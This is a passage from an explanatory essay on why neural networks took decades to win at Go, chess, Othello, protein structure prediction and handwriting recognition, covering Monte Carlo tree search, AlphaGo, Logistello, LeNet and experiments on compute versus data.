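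Silver and colleagues also tried learning with almost no built-in knowledge. Their program RLGO used a weighted sum of about a million small patterns of stones, learned the weights from self-play, and reached a rating of 1350. When they had it retrain before every move on quick games from the current position, its rating rose to 2130. Learning what matters in one position was evidently much easier than learning an evaluation that works for every position. Monte Carlo tree search takes this idea to its limit by making a new estimate for each position it considers.

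### Monte Carlo tree search

A Monte Carlo program estimates who is ahead by playing the game to the end many times with random moves and counting the wins. This works in Go because a random game ends with a board that is easy to score, as long as the players do not fill in their own eyes. Bernd Brügmann wrote such a program in 1993, the same year as the Salk Institute's network, but Coulom writes in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* that people did not take it seriously.

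Purely random games give misleading results when the opponent has a single strong reply, because random play seldom finds it. Tree search deals with this by sending more games through the moves that have done well so far. It repeats four steps, usually thousands of times per move:

1. **Descent.** From the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring moves until it reaches the edge of the tree it has stored.
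2. **Roll-out.** It plays random or nearly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. **Update.** It records the visit and the result at each stored position along the way.
4. **Growth.** It adds the first new position from the roll-out to the tree.

The score used in the descent must leave room for moves that were unlucky at first. The best-known formula is

score(*a*) = *W*(*a*) / *N*(*a*) + *C* √(ln *N* / *N*(*a*))

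where *N* is the number of simulations from the position, *N*(*a*) the number that tried move *a*, and *W*(*a*) the number of those that won. The constant *C* sets how much to explore. Suppose the program has run 100 simulations, move A has won 48 of 80, move B has won 10 of 20, and *C* is 0.5. A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the program tries B next, although A has the better record.

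Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone, which used a different formula for the same purpose, won a 9 × 9 tournament in 2006 ahead of GNU Go and NeuroGo. Coulom thought luck was probably a main factor in the win. In matches of 100 games against GNU Go, Crazy Stone won 25% with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. It was still the weaker program, though it seemed to improve with more time. Coulom also doubted that it was reasonable to search a whole 19 × 19 board as a single tree.

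A year later, the French program MoGo won on the full board with such a search. By about 2011, the strongest program on a popular server was Zen, at 4 dan, nine ranks above the best hand-written programs. Gelly and Silver (2011) report in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* that MoGo was the first program to reach dan level on the 9 × 9 board. Fuego beat a top professional in an even game on that board in 2009. On the full board, professionals still lost only when they gave the program six or more extra stones.

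Much of this improvement came from additions to the basic method. MoGo shared results between related positions, on the assumption that a move that helps later in a simulation is often good now. Programmers also made the roll-outs less random. Crazy Stone used about 30,000 small patterns, collected automatically from games, to guide both the tree search and the roll-outs. The new leading method was therefore partly learned. But a single decision could involve millions of simulated moves, so programs needed knowledge they could apply very quickly, and neural networks were too slow. By 2014, many people in the field thought the quality of this knowledge was what limited further progress.

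### Predicting expert moves

Researchers returned to neural networks for Go by training them to predict expert moves. Millions of recorded positions were available, each paired with the move the expert had played, and the trained network could suggest moves to a tree search.

Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a small convolutional network this way in 2008. Two groups independently scaled up the idea in 2014. One was Clark and Storkey at the University of Edinburgh, in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, and the other was Maddison and colleagues, mostly at Google. The table shows how often each network's first choice matched the expert's move.

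| Network | Size | Training games | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Nair, 2008 | 2 layers, with 15 filters in the first | Professional games | 34.6%, or 36.9% for several networks combined |
| Clark and Storkey, 2014 | 8 layers, up to 64 filters each | 81,000 professional games | 41.1% |
| The same design | The same | 86,000 games between strong online players | 44.4% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 2014 | 12 layers, 2.3 million weights | 160,000 online games with 29.4 million positions | 55.2% |
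| AlphaGo, 2016 | 13 layers, up to 256 filters each | About 30 million positions from the same server | 57.0% |

Good players often disagree about which move to play, so it is impossible to predict all their moves. One of Maddison's co-authors, a 6 dan amateur, predicted about 52% of the moves in a sample. The 2008 network did no better than Crazy Stone's patterns, which predicted 35%.

These figures understate the progress up to 2014. Sutskever and Nair's network also received the preceding moves as input, which helped because experts often reply close to the last move. Without those moves, its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8%. Clark and Storkey left out the preceding moves because they wanted their network to judge the stones on the board. The fairer comparison on professional games is therefore between Sutskever and Nair's 21.8% and their 41.1%.

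Earlier move predictors had been weak players. GNU Go consistently beat the one that Erik van der Werf and colleagues built in 2003, which they took as confirmation that move prediction was not enough. Maddison and colleagues showed how much this conclusion depended on the size of the network by having networks of different sizes play GNU Go without any search.

| Network | Accuracy | Games won against GNU Go |
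|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters each | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters each | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters each | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters each | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Ten percentage points of accuracy made the difference between almost always losing and usually winning. Each side makes over a hundred moves in a game of Go, and one serious blunder can lose it, so a modest improvement per move adds up. However, accuracy is not a complete measure of strength. Clark and Storkey's network won 85% to 91% of its games against GNU Go with a much lower accuracy, probably because it could not rely on the preceding moves.

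Much of the design of these networks dates from 1993. They applied the same filters over the whole board and had an output for every point. Maddison's network also gave each point its own adjustable constant, a feature that had let the 1993 network account for the edge of the board. Both groups also tested an idea that Schraudolph and colleagues had found awkward in training, which was to force the filters to be symmetrical because a reflected position has the same value. This added almost two percentage points in Clark and Storkey's medium-sized network. In Maddison's tests, it added one percentage point with three layers and nothing with six, apparently because the larger network could learn the symmetry from the games.

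The biggest change was in scale. Maddison's network had 630 million connections to compute for each position. The 1993 network needed at most about 40,000 multiplications, since it had fewer than 500 weights and used each of them no more than 81 times. Clark and Storkey trained for four days on one graphics processor, and Maddison and colleagues used 50 processors at once.

Tree search was still ahead of neural networks at the end of 2014. Without search, Maddison's network won 47% of its games against the program Pachi when Pachi ran 10,000 roll-outs per move, but only 11% when Pachi ran 100,000. The obvious next step was to combine the two, but the network could process only about 850 positions per second, while the search ran 47,000 roll-outs per second. Maddison and colleagues let the search continue without waiting for the network, and added the network's recommendations to the tree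 when they arrived. The combination beat the network alone in 87% of games.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo extended this work with a second type of network. Its policy network was the move predictor, which gives a probability *P* to each legal move. Its value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, the task at which neural networks had struggled since 1993. During the descent through the tree, AlphaGo chose the move with the highest value of

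*Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

where *Q*(*a*) is the average result of the simulations that tried the move and *c* is a constant. An untried move that experts would probably play gets a large bonus, and the bonus shrinks as the visits accumulate. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast roll-out.

The value network was harder to train than the policy network. DeepMind's researchers first used complete human games, labelling every position with the final result. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could memorise games instead of learning to judge positions. With results coded as +1 and −1, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

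Preventing memorisation required more independent results than 160,000 human games could supply. The researchers improved a copy of the policy network through self-play until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. They used it to generate 30 million new games and took one position from each. Training on these positions gave an error of 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on new positions, so the memorisation had almost disappeared. Unlike in TD-Gammon, the role of self-play here was to produce more labelled data than people could.

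DeepMind then removed parts of the program and had the resulting versions play each other at five seconds per move to measure what each part contributed. In versions without the policy network, simpler learned patterns guided the search.

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and roll-outs | 2890 |
| Policy network and roll-outs | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
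| Value network and roll-outs | 2077 |
| Value network | 1655 |
| Policy network, without search | 1517 |
| Roll-outs | 1457 |

On the same scale, Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs, were rated about 1900. A tree search with the policy network and ordinary roll-outs was about 500 points stronger, so neural networks would have overtaken the older programs even without a value network. With only one of the two evaluators, AlphaGo was stronger using roll-outs than using the value network. Using both added more than 470 points over roll-outs alone, presumably because they made different mistakes.

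Speed mattered as much in Go as it had in chess. AlphaGo's most accurate move predictor averaged its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took about eight times as long. A version of the full program that used this predictor won only about 5% of its games against the standard version.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind had used 50 graphics processors for about four weeks to train the networks that played Fan Hui.

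### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo still depended on human games, roll-outs, and 48 kinds of input that included Go concepts such as liberties (the empty points next to a group). AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, dropped all three. Its only inputs were the stones on the board now and over the previous seven moves, and whose turn it was. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the value.

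The program learned by imitating its own search. At each move of a self-play game it ran 1,600 simulations, guided by the network. The share of visits that each move received is usually a better recommendation than the network's first guess, because it takes the consequences into account. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*)

where *v* is the network's value for the position, *z* the actual result of the game, *p* the network's move probabilities and π the shares of visits. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.30, and the search then spends 1,200 of its 1,600 visits on it. Training moves the 0.30 towards 0.75. The next search starts from a better guess and can look further in the right places.

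AlphaGo Zero avoided several problems of the 1990s. It compared its score for every position with the final result of the game, so it gained nothing from scoring them all as 0, the shortcut Thrun had to guard against. Each position also came with recommended probabilities for every legal move, which gave the program far more information than a single number. To get the variety that dice provide in backgammon, it added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search and picked its early moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them.

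After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained the same type of network on human games. That network predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Accuracy on expert moves was a useful measure of strength only while programs were weaker than experts.

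AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo came partly from its new network design, not only from dropping human data. It used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, so that researchers can train networks with many more layers. In DeepMind's comparisons, the residual design raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added roughly another 600.

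In December 2017, AlphaZero applied nearly the same program to chess and shogi. It no longer used the symmetries of the Go board, which those games lack, and it allowed for draws. In chess, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion program. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

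Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggested in their 2017 paper that Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks because it averages many evaluations, so their errors partly cancel. Alpha-beta search, by contrast, can choose a move because of a single large error. The argument is plausible, but Stockfish's later success with a neural evaluation shows that alpha-beta search can also work well with a network.

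AlphaZero also had far more practice, playing 44 million games of chess against itself, about 18,000 times as many as NeuroChess had played. Even if most of its early, nearly random games were draws, a small share with a winner would have given it plenty to learn from. DeepMind generated the games over nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips. Each chip could perform at most 92 trillion operations per second, so self-play used at most about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took roughly 10^22 multiplications, judging from the size of its network and the number of positions it evaluated. By the same kind of estimate, the 1993 Go network needed at most about 10^12 multiplications for its 3,000 games.

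## Which learned methods of the same period did win?

Slow computers and small data sets held neural networks back in speech, translation, chess and Go, but learned methods succeeded in other areas with the same computers. TD-Gammon kept its lead in backgammon, and during the 1990s learned systems also became the leading methods for playing Othello, predicting one aspect of protein structure, and reading handwritten digits. Slow computers alone therefore cannot explain the failures.

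### Logistello

Othello players take turns placing two-coloured discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips every line of opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs, and the player with more discs at the end wins. In August 1997, Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games to none. It ran on an ordinary PC, and according to *Frequently asked questions about the match*, its methods and hundreds of its games were public, so people could prepare against it.

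Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, explains how the program scored a position. It looked at 46 overlapping patterns, including rows, columns, diagonals and blocks of squares around the corners. It read the contents of each pattern as a number in base 3, with white as 0, an empty square as 1 and black as 2, and looked up the value at that entry in the pattern's table. For example, three squares containing white, empty and black give 0 × 9 + 1 × 3 + 2 = 5, which is entry 5. The table for the nine squares around a corner had 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, one for each possible arrangement. The score was the sum of the 46 values and one more that depended on whether the number of empty squares was odd or even.

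Logistello had separate tables for 13 stages of the game, with about 1.2 million weights altogether, but it scored a position with only 47 look-ups and the additions to combine them. It had more than 80 times as many weights as Thrun's chess network but did about 1/300 as much arithmetic per position, because it used very few of its weights at a time. The Stockfish network of 2020 did the same. On a 1997 PC, Logistello could search 160,000 positions per second.

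Buro fitted the weights to several million positions from games the program had played against itself. Each position had a score, either the exact result under best play or an approximation. Exact results were quick to compute in Othello because a game lasts at most 60 moves, and the fastest programs could work out the winner within minutes when about 26 moves were left. Buro then used linear regression to find the weights that minimized the total squared error.

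Fitting all the weights together made Logistello much stronger. An earlier version had estimated the value of each arrangement separately. A disc in a corner belongs to six of the patterns, so separate estimates could count its value several times. With the same patterns and training positions, the new version scored between 65% and 74% against the old one when both searched to the same depth. Buro judged the improvement equal to searching two half-moves deeper, or to using a computer ten times as fast.

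The program also used regression to decide where to search. The result of a search four half-moves deep is a good predictor of the result eight half-moves deep:

*v*₈ ≈ *a* *v*₄ + *b*

The program skipped the deeper search if the predicted value was outside the range that could affect the choice of move by at least 1.5 times the typical prediction error. This version scored 74% over 70 games against one that searched every line. A refined version played as well as the full search in one twenty-fifth of the time. The method works only with a reasonably good evaluation function, because otherwise shallow and deep searches disagree too often. Better learned weights therefore made deeper search possible, whereas in chess a neural evaluation had left too little time for it.

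Logistello's rivals used the same kind of search. Most of their programmers still chose features and weights by hand, although some older programs had stored values for the edges of the board in tables. Buro extended that technique to the whole board and fitted the values to data. Othello also attracted less money than chess. The prize for the Murakami match was $4,000, compared with $1.1 million for Kasparov's match against Deep Blue, so the established Othello programs had probably received less work than their chess counterparts.

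Neural networks did much worse at Othello than at backgammon in the same years, so the choice of game does not explain everything. Leouski and Utgoff trained one by temporal differences and self-play, much as Tesauro had done in backgammon, but it reached only an intermediate level (*What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello*, 1996).

Logistello won all 22 of its games in a 1997 computer tournament, according to *Tournament Results*. It retired from regular competition in January 1998, and the review page *Logistello* credits it with inspiring many other programs. Buro still regarded its methods as the state of the art in 2000. He thought chess and Go were attractive games to try them in next, but learned evaluations did not take the lead in either game for at least another 16 years.

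### The secondary structure of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, folded into a particular shape. Some stretches of the chain wind into helices, others lie side by side in sheets, and biologists call the rest coil. The arrangement of these stretches along the chain is the protein's secondary structure. In the 1980s, researchers were using genetic engineering to find protein sequences much faster than they could determine the proteins' shapes with X-rays, so a program that predicted even a protein's secondary structure from its sequence would have been useful.

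The common methods for predicting protein secondary structure dated from the 1970s. The most reliable, by Barry Robson and colleagues, used known structures to estimate how strongly the amino acid at each of 17 positions around a given point favoured a helix, a sheet or coil at that point, then added up the estimates. On proteins whose structures became known later, the three most popular methods were right at 50% to 53% of positions. *Predicting the Secondary Structure of Globular Proteins Using Neural Network Models* (Qian and Sejnowski, 1988) later used test proteins in which 54.7% of positions were coil. A program that always answered "coil" would have scored better on those proteins than the older methods had on theirs.

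Qian and Sejnowski trained a neural network on about 18,000 labelled positions from known protein structures. Its input was a window of 13 amino acids, and it predicted the structure at the middle one. A second network corrected the first one's predictions using those for neighbouring positions, mainly by joining fragments and removing isolated errors. Together the networks were right 64.3% of the time on 15 proteins, almost none of which had relatives in the training set. The researchers stopped training when the score on these same test proteins was highest, so the figure is slightly too high.

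When Qian and Sejnowski retrained their system on 22 of the 25 proteins that Robson had used, it scored 61.9% on ten other proteins, compared with 51.2% for Robson's method, so the improvement did not come from more training data. A less common method from 1986, which searched known proteins for similar short sequences, came closer at about 59.7%, although it was tested on different proteins.

The network's hidden units contributed almost nothing. A single network scored 62.7% with 40 hidden units and 62.5% with none. Without hidden units, the network was a weighted sum with 822 parameters, much like Robson's method, but training adjusted all the weights together, while Robson had estimated each contribution separately. Buro later found that adjusting the weights together had the same advantage in Othello. Only one input was on at each position in the window, so a prediction took about 40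 additions. There was also no opponent who could exploit a slow or mistaken answer.

Qian and Sejnowski thought that methods based on a short stretch of a single sequence could not get much above 70% accuracy, and that knowing more structures would help little. Rost (2001) recalls in *Protein Secondary Structure Prediction Continues to Rise* that accuracy seemed to have stalled slightly above 60%. In 1993 a neural network passed 70% because its designers changed the input.

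In *Prediction of protein secondary structure at better than 70% accuracy* (1993), Rost and Sander gave their network the aligned sequences of a family of related proteins. Evolution changes a protein's sequence much faster than its shape, so relatives usually fold the same way even when many of their amino acids differ. If every relative has a water-repelling amino acid at a certain position, that position is probably inside the folded protein, where water cannot reach it. A position that varies freely is more likely to be on the surface. Researchers can see this difference only by comparing sequences, but they don't need to know the relatives' structures.

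The network trained on only 130 protein chains with known structures and was right 70.8% of the time. Rost and Sander tested it by repeatedly leaving out a seventh of the proteins, and again on 26 newly solved structures. The alignments accounted for six to eight percentage points of its accuracy, so without them the network would have done about as well as the one from 1988. Biologists had suggested using related sequences long before, and an earlier automatic method had tried it. *Protein secondary structure prediction* (1995) also attributes the rise in accuracy to alignments. The data was therefore at least as important as the neural network.

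The lead grew as biologists sequenced more proteins. In a test on 195 new structures around 2000, Rost and Sander's method scored 71.9% with its usual alignments. With larger databases and a better search for distant relatives, a network trained in 1994 scored 75.1%. The best methods reached about 77%, and all six that Rost compared in detail used neural networks. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, also a neural network that took in aligned sequences, predicted the complete shapes of many proteins with near-experimental accuracy.

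### Digits and bank cheques

Convolutional networks had their first large commercial success in handwriting recognition. In the usual recogniser, engineers designed the part that measured features of the image, and a learned classifier used those features to identify the character. At AT&T, Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, combined conventional techniques with a neural network and found that the system compared well with other leading ones. A year later, the same laboratory let the network learn the features too.

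Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, used digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They trained the network on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits, each scaled to 16 × 16 pixels. The network applied small filters across the whole image, as the 1993 Go network did across the board. Between the filter layers, it averaged neighbouring values, so that a slight shift in a pen stroke made little difference. Because the filters were shared, the network had only 2,578 parameters for its 98,442 connections. Training took three days on a workstation.

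The network misread 3.4% of 2,707 test digits. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, where the error rate was about 4.6%. A post office can send doubtful cases to a person, and when the network rejected the 9% of handwritten digits it was least sure of, its error rate on the rest fell to 1%. The researchers chose the cut-off for rejection using the test digits, so it would probably have worked slightly less well on new mail. With a signal-processing chip, the complete reader handled 10 to 12 digits per second, including image capture.

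By 1998 the group had a larger network, LeNet-5, and 60,000 training images. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared LeNet-5 with other learned methods on 10,000 new digits. The strongest rival was a support vector machine, which classifies an image by comparing it with selected training examples. The computing requirements in the table are partly estimates based on the sizes given in the paper.

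| Method | Error | Multiplications per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of pixels | 12% | 8,000 |
| Closest training image | 5.0% | 24 million |
| Ordinary network, 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 240,000 |
| LeNet-1, a small convolutional network | 1.7% | 100,000 |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% | 14 million |
| Support vector machine, reduced for speed | 1.1% | 650,000 |
| Support vector machine, best version | 0.8% | 28 million |
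| LeNet-5, with distorted copies of the training images | 0.8% | 400,000 |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% | 460,000 |

The measurements are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, so the last three methods were nearly tied in accuracy. The networks' clear advantage was in computation, since LeNet-5 needed about 70 times fewer multiplications than the best support vector machine. In chess and speech recognition, neural networks had usually needed more computation than the alternatives.

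LeNet-1 was the state of the art for several years until support vector machines and two other methods overtook it. The AT&T group then caught up by building larger networks that made use of the larger training set. They noted that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have taken weeks to train and needed more data than existed then.

The networks' own developers ran this comparison, and all the methods in it worked directly on the pixels, so it does not show how LeNet-5 compared with recognisers built on hand-designed features. Bank cheques provided a more independent test. A cheque reader has to find the amount, cut it into characters and recognise them. In the AT&T system, hand-coded rules proposed many ways to cut the amount, and LeNet-5 scored the resulting pieces. The program then looked for the best-scoring sequence that formed a valid amount. The network had first trained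 on 500,000 character images.

Banks considered a cheque-reading system worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error and leave the rest to people. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, made errors on 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly with the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger network, more training data and better use of the rules for writing amounts. In 1995, outside companies that assembled such systems found it better than the commercial alternatives.

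American banks began using the reader in June 1996. Two years later it was processing millions of cheques per day, although the introduction to the 1998 paper gives the figure as millions per month. Even at the lower figure, it was a large commercial system. Neural networks remained the best or nearly the best method for digit recognition in the following decades.

### Sixteen years from cheques to photographs

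The AT&T researchers had chosen digits partly because they were easy. The images were black and white, there were only ten possible answers, and the digits usually stood out from the background. Photographs have none of these advantages. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues hoped to apply their methods to visual scenes, and expected recognition systems to depend increasingly on learning as computers became faster and data more plentiful. But hand-designed features combined with learned classifiers remained the standard approach for general photographs through the 2000s.

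In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the annual ImageNet competition with a convolutional network trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from the network's top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The winning network used the same basic design as LeNet-5 but had about 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many.

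Convolutional networks had therefore been reading cheques for 16 years before one outperformed other methods on photographs. Someone who saw the cheque reader in 1996 and expected the same method to succeed on photographs soon would have picked the right method, but far too early.

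## Was the missing ingredient compute, data, ideas or persistence?

The 16-year gap between cheques and photographs was short compared with the delays in speech, translation, chess and Go. People who worked through those years have offered several explanations, and other researchers have since tested some of them by running old methods on new computers, or new methods at the old scale. Slow computers contributed to the delays in every field. Better designs also mattered, but some helped little until computers were fast enough. A shortage of data explains less than people often suppose.

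### Hinton's explanation

Most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. The best-known explanation of why it failed comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on the method. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he attributed the failure to computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, and badly chosen starting weights in deep networks. The popular explanation had been that backpropagation couldn't make good use of several hidden layers, while support vector machines needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory.

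Another version of Hinton's list, in University of Waterloo lecture slides, adds a fourth item, the wrong nonlinearity (the curve that each unit applies to its weighted sum). In this version, data sets were thousands of times too small and computers were millions of times too slow. The two versions differ by a factor of about a thousand on computer speed, so these numbers are only impressions.

Researchers at the time argued about theory and whether the method had a future. In 1995 Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that they would not, and that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton thought both men were wrong, because the method was not hopeless and a lack of theory was not what held it back.

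The two technical items on the list are the easiest to check. Backpropagation sends an error signal back through the network, multiplying it by each layer's weights. Suppose the starting weights are random, between −0.05 and 0.05, and the units' activation function has a slope of 1.14 near zero. With 100 units per layer, the signal shrinks to about a third of its size at each layer. After five layers only 0.4% remains, so the early layers hardly learn. With 1,000 units per layer, the same range of weights keeps the signal at about its original size.

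Bad starting weights could therefore ruin a deep network, but the fix is simply to match the range of those weights to the width of the layers. LeCun's laboratory was already adjusting the range to the number of inputs in 1989. Pre-training, which the Toronto speech researchers used in 2009, was a more elaborate fix that set the starting weights layer by layer without labels. Hinton, in *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, recommended it for both poor optimisation and a shortage of labels. Pre-training revived interest in deep networks, but *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Maas, Qi and colleagues, 2014) reports that speech researchers later got nearly identical results without it, using random starting weights.

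### Old methods on faster computers

Training was slow. In the late 1980s, Waibel's *Consonant Recognition by Modular Construction of Large Phonemic Time-Delay Neural Networks* described a network with about 6,000 connections that distinguished three consonants. A version for six consonants had more than twice as many connections and took more than two weeks to train on a four-processor Alliant computer. All the recordings were of one man reading isolated Japanese words in a soundproof booth. Waibel concluded that nobody could train a single network for all of speech in a reasonable time.

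Waibel's solution was to build the larger network from smaller ones. He trained one network on *b*, *d* and *g* and another on *p*, *t* and *k*. Taking the stronger answer from the two gave only 60.5% accuracy, because neither network had learned to reject the other's consonants. He then froze the first layer of each, added four new units between them, retrained the upper layers, and briefly adjusted all the weights. The combined network was 98.6% accurate, compared with 98.3% for the network trained in one piece, and took between a third and a half of the time to train. The idea was clever, but the speech network with which Microsoft beat a Gaussian system in 2011 was much larger, with 45 million weights.

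A cleaner test of the role of computing power is to keep the old method and change only the computer. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) came close to doing this in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They used ordinary fully connected networks with random starting weights, the same S-shaped activation function as LeNet-5, and plain backpropagation. Their graphics processor trained the networks 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. They tested the networks on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.8%.

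| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best earlier result was 0.39%, from a convolutional network with pre-training. A committee of the plain networks lowered the record to 0.31% in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011). Neither the starting weights nor the nonlinearity had been a fundamental obstacle, at least for digits. Cireşan's range for the starting weights happened to suit layers of this width.

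The best network would have taken about six months to train on an ordinary processor of 2010. Processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower, so the same training would have taken more than ten years. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

Their experiment did include one newer idea. Before every pass through the data, the program stretched, rotated and warped all the images, using a method from 2003 that imitates small hand tremors. The network trained on at least 80 million images this way and rarely received the same one twice. Without this variety, a network with 12 million weights could have memorised the 60,000 original digits. Computing power had in effect replaced labelled data, but only because a warped digit keeps its label, and warping old translations would not produce new ones.

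Training the network that set a record on digits in 2010 took more than 10^15 weight adjustments, counting one for each weight and each image. In 1998, Robinson and colleagues had already made about 10^15 adjustments to SPRACH's largest speech network, in 21 days of training on purpose-built hardware. Their recogniser was still well behind its best Gaussian rivals. Microsoft's 2011 network needed about 5 × 10^15 adjustments for a single pass through its 300 hours of speech, and ten passes would have taken the 1998 hardware almost three years. The 1998 group's shortfall in computing power was probably closer to a factor of 50 than to thousands.

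### New methods at the old scale

The opposite test is to apply today's knowledge on an old computer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried this in a 2022 post, "Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now", which Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turned into course exercises. He rebuilt a 9,760-parameter digit network from LeCun's laboratory, a larger relative of the 1989 postal network described earlier. Training took three days on the original Sun workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

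The original digits no longer seem to exist, so Karpathy shrank MNIST images to 16 × 16 pixels and kept the original set sizes, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The original network's error rate was 5.0% and the reconstruction's was 4.1%. He then added modern techniques one at a time.

| Training method | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Modern error measure for classification | 7,291 | 4.38% |
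| The above and a modern optimiser, AdamW | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| The above and images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| The above, dropout and a simpler nonlinearity | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the modern techniques with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

The modern error measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct digit. It let the network fit the training images perfectly, which made memorisation the main problem. Shifted images and dropout make memorisation harder, and they account for most of the improvement. The number of mistakes went from 82 to 87 after the first change and to 72 after the second, which could be chance. Karpathy found that changing the nonlinearity alone gave no substantial gain, so the evidence for the fourth item on Hinton's list is weak here as well.

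Modern ideas removed about 60% of the errors without more data or a larger network. They required more passes through the images, which would have extended training in 1989 from three days to almost twelve, but a laboratory could have waited that long. Seven times as much data removed a third of the errors, but Karpathy trained that version for 100 passes. It went through 30 times as many images in total as the original, which would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation. More data would have been of limited use in 1989 without a faster computer.

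Karpathy judged every change by the same test digits, so the final figures are probably slightly too good. More importantly, neural networks were already winning at digit recognition, so the experiment cannot show whether the same techniques would have made them succeed in chess or translation. After these improvements he ran out of easy gains and thought further progress would need a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

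### How much was a shortage of data to blame?

The case that data was the missing ingredient is strongest for recognizing photographs. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet, an image collection so large that most of her colleagues thought it ludicrous. Nothing comparable existed in the 1990s, and ImageNet proved essential for showing what networks trained on graphics processors could do.

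The argument that data was the missing ingredient is much weaker for speech. SPRACH had 142 hours of broadcast speech in 1998, while the deep network that later slightly outperformed IBM's adapted Gaussian system on broadcast news needed only 50. SPRACH therefore had more than enough recordings for a deep network to compete with the Gaussian systems.

By 1993, the obstacle in English-French translation was also a lack of computing power rather than text. Chess and Go programs eventually produced their own data through self-play, so their shortage of data was really a shortage of computing power.

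### Depth, size and context in speech networks

If speech researchers had enough data, their design may have been at fault. Maas and colleagues used 2,100 hours of telephone conversations to examine which features of the new speech networks mattered. They varied the number of hidden layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. All the networks used the same speaker-adapted input and the same 8,725 tied states, which stand for pieces of phones in context. The table gives word error rates on a test set from 2000, then on a harder one from 2003. A Gaussian system with 3.2 million bell curves had error rates of 26.9% and 39.5%.

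| Hidden layers | 36 million weights | 100 million weights | 200 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% / 43.2% | 24.6% / 42.4% | 24.3% / 42.8% |
| 3 | 21.4% / 38.2% | 20.6% / 37.3% | 20.1% / 37.0% |
| 5 | 20.6% / 37.4% | 19.8% / 36.7% | 19.3% / 36.0% |
| 7 | 20.7% / 37.3% | 19.8% / 36.4% | 19.3% / 36.2% |

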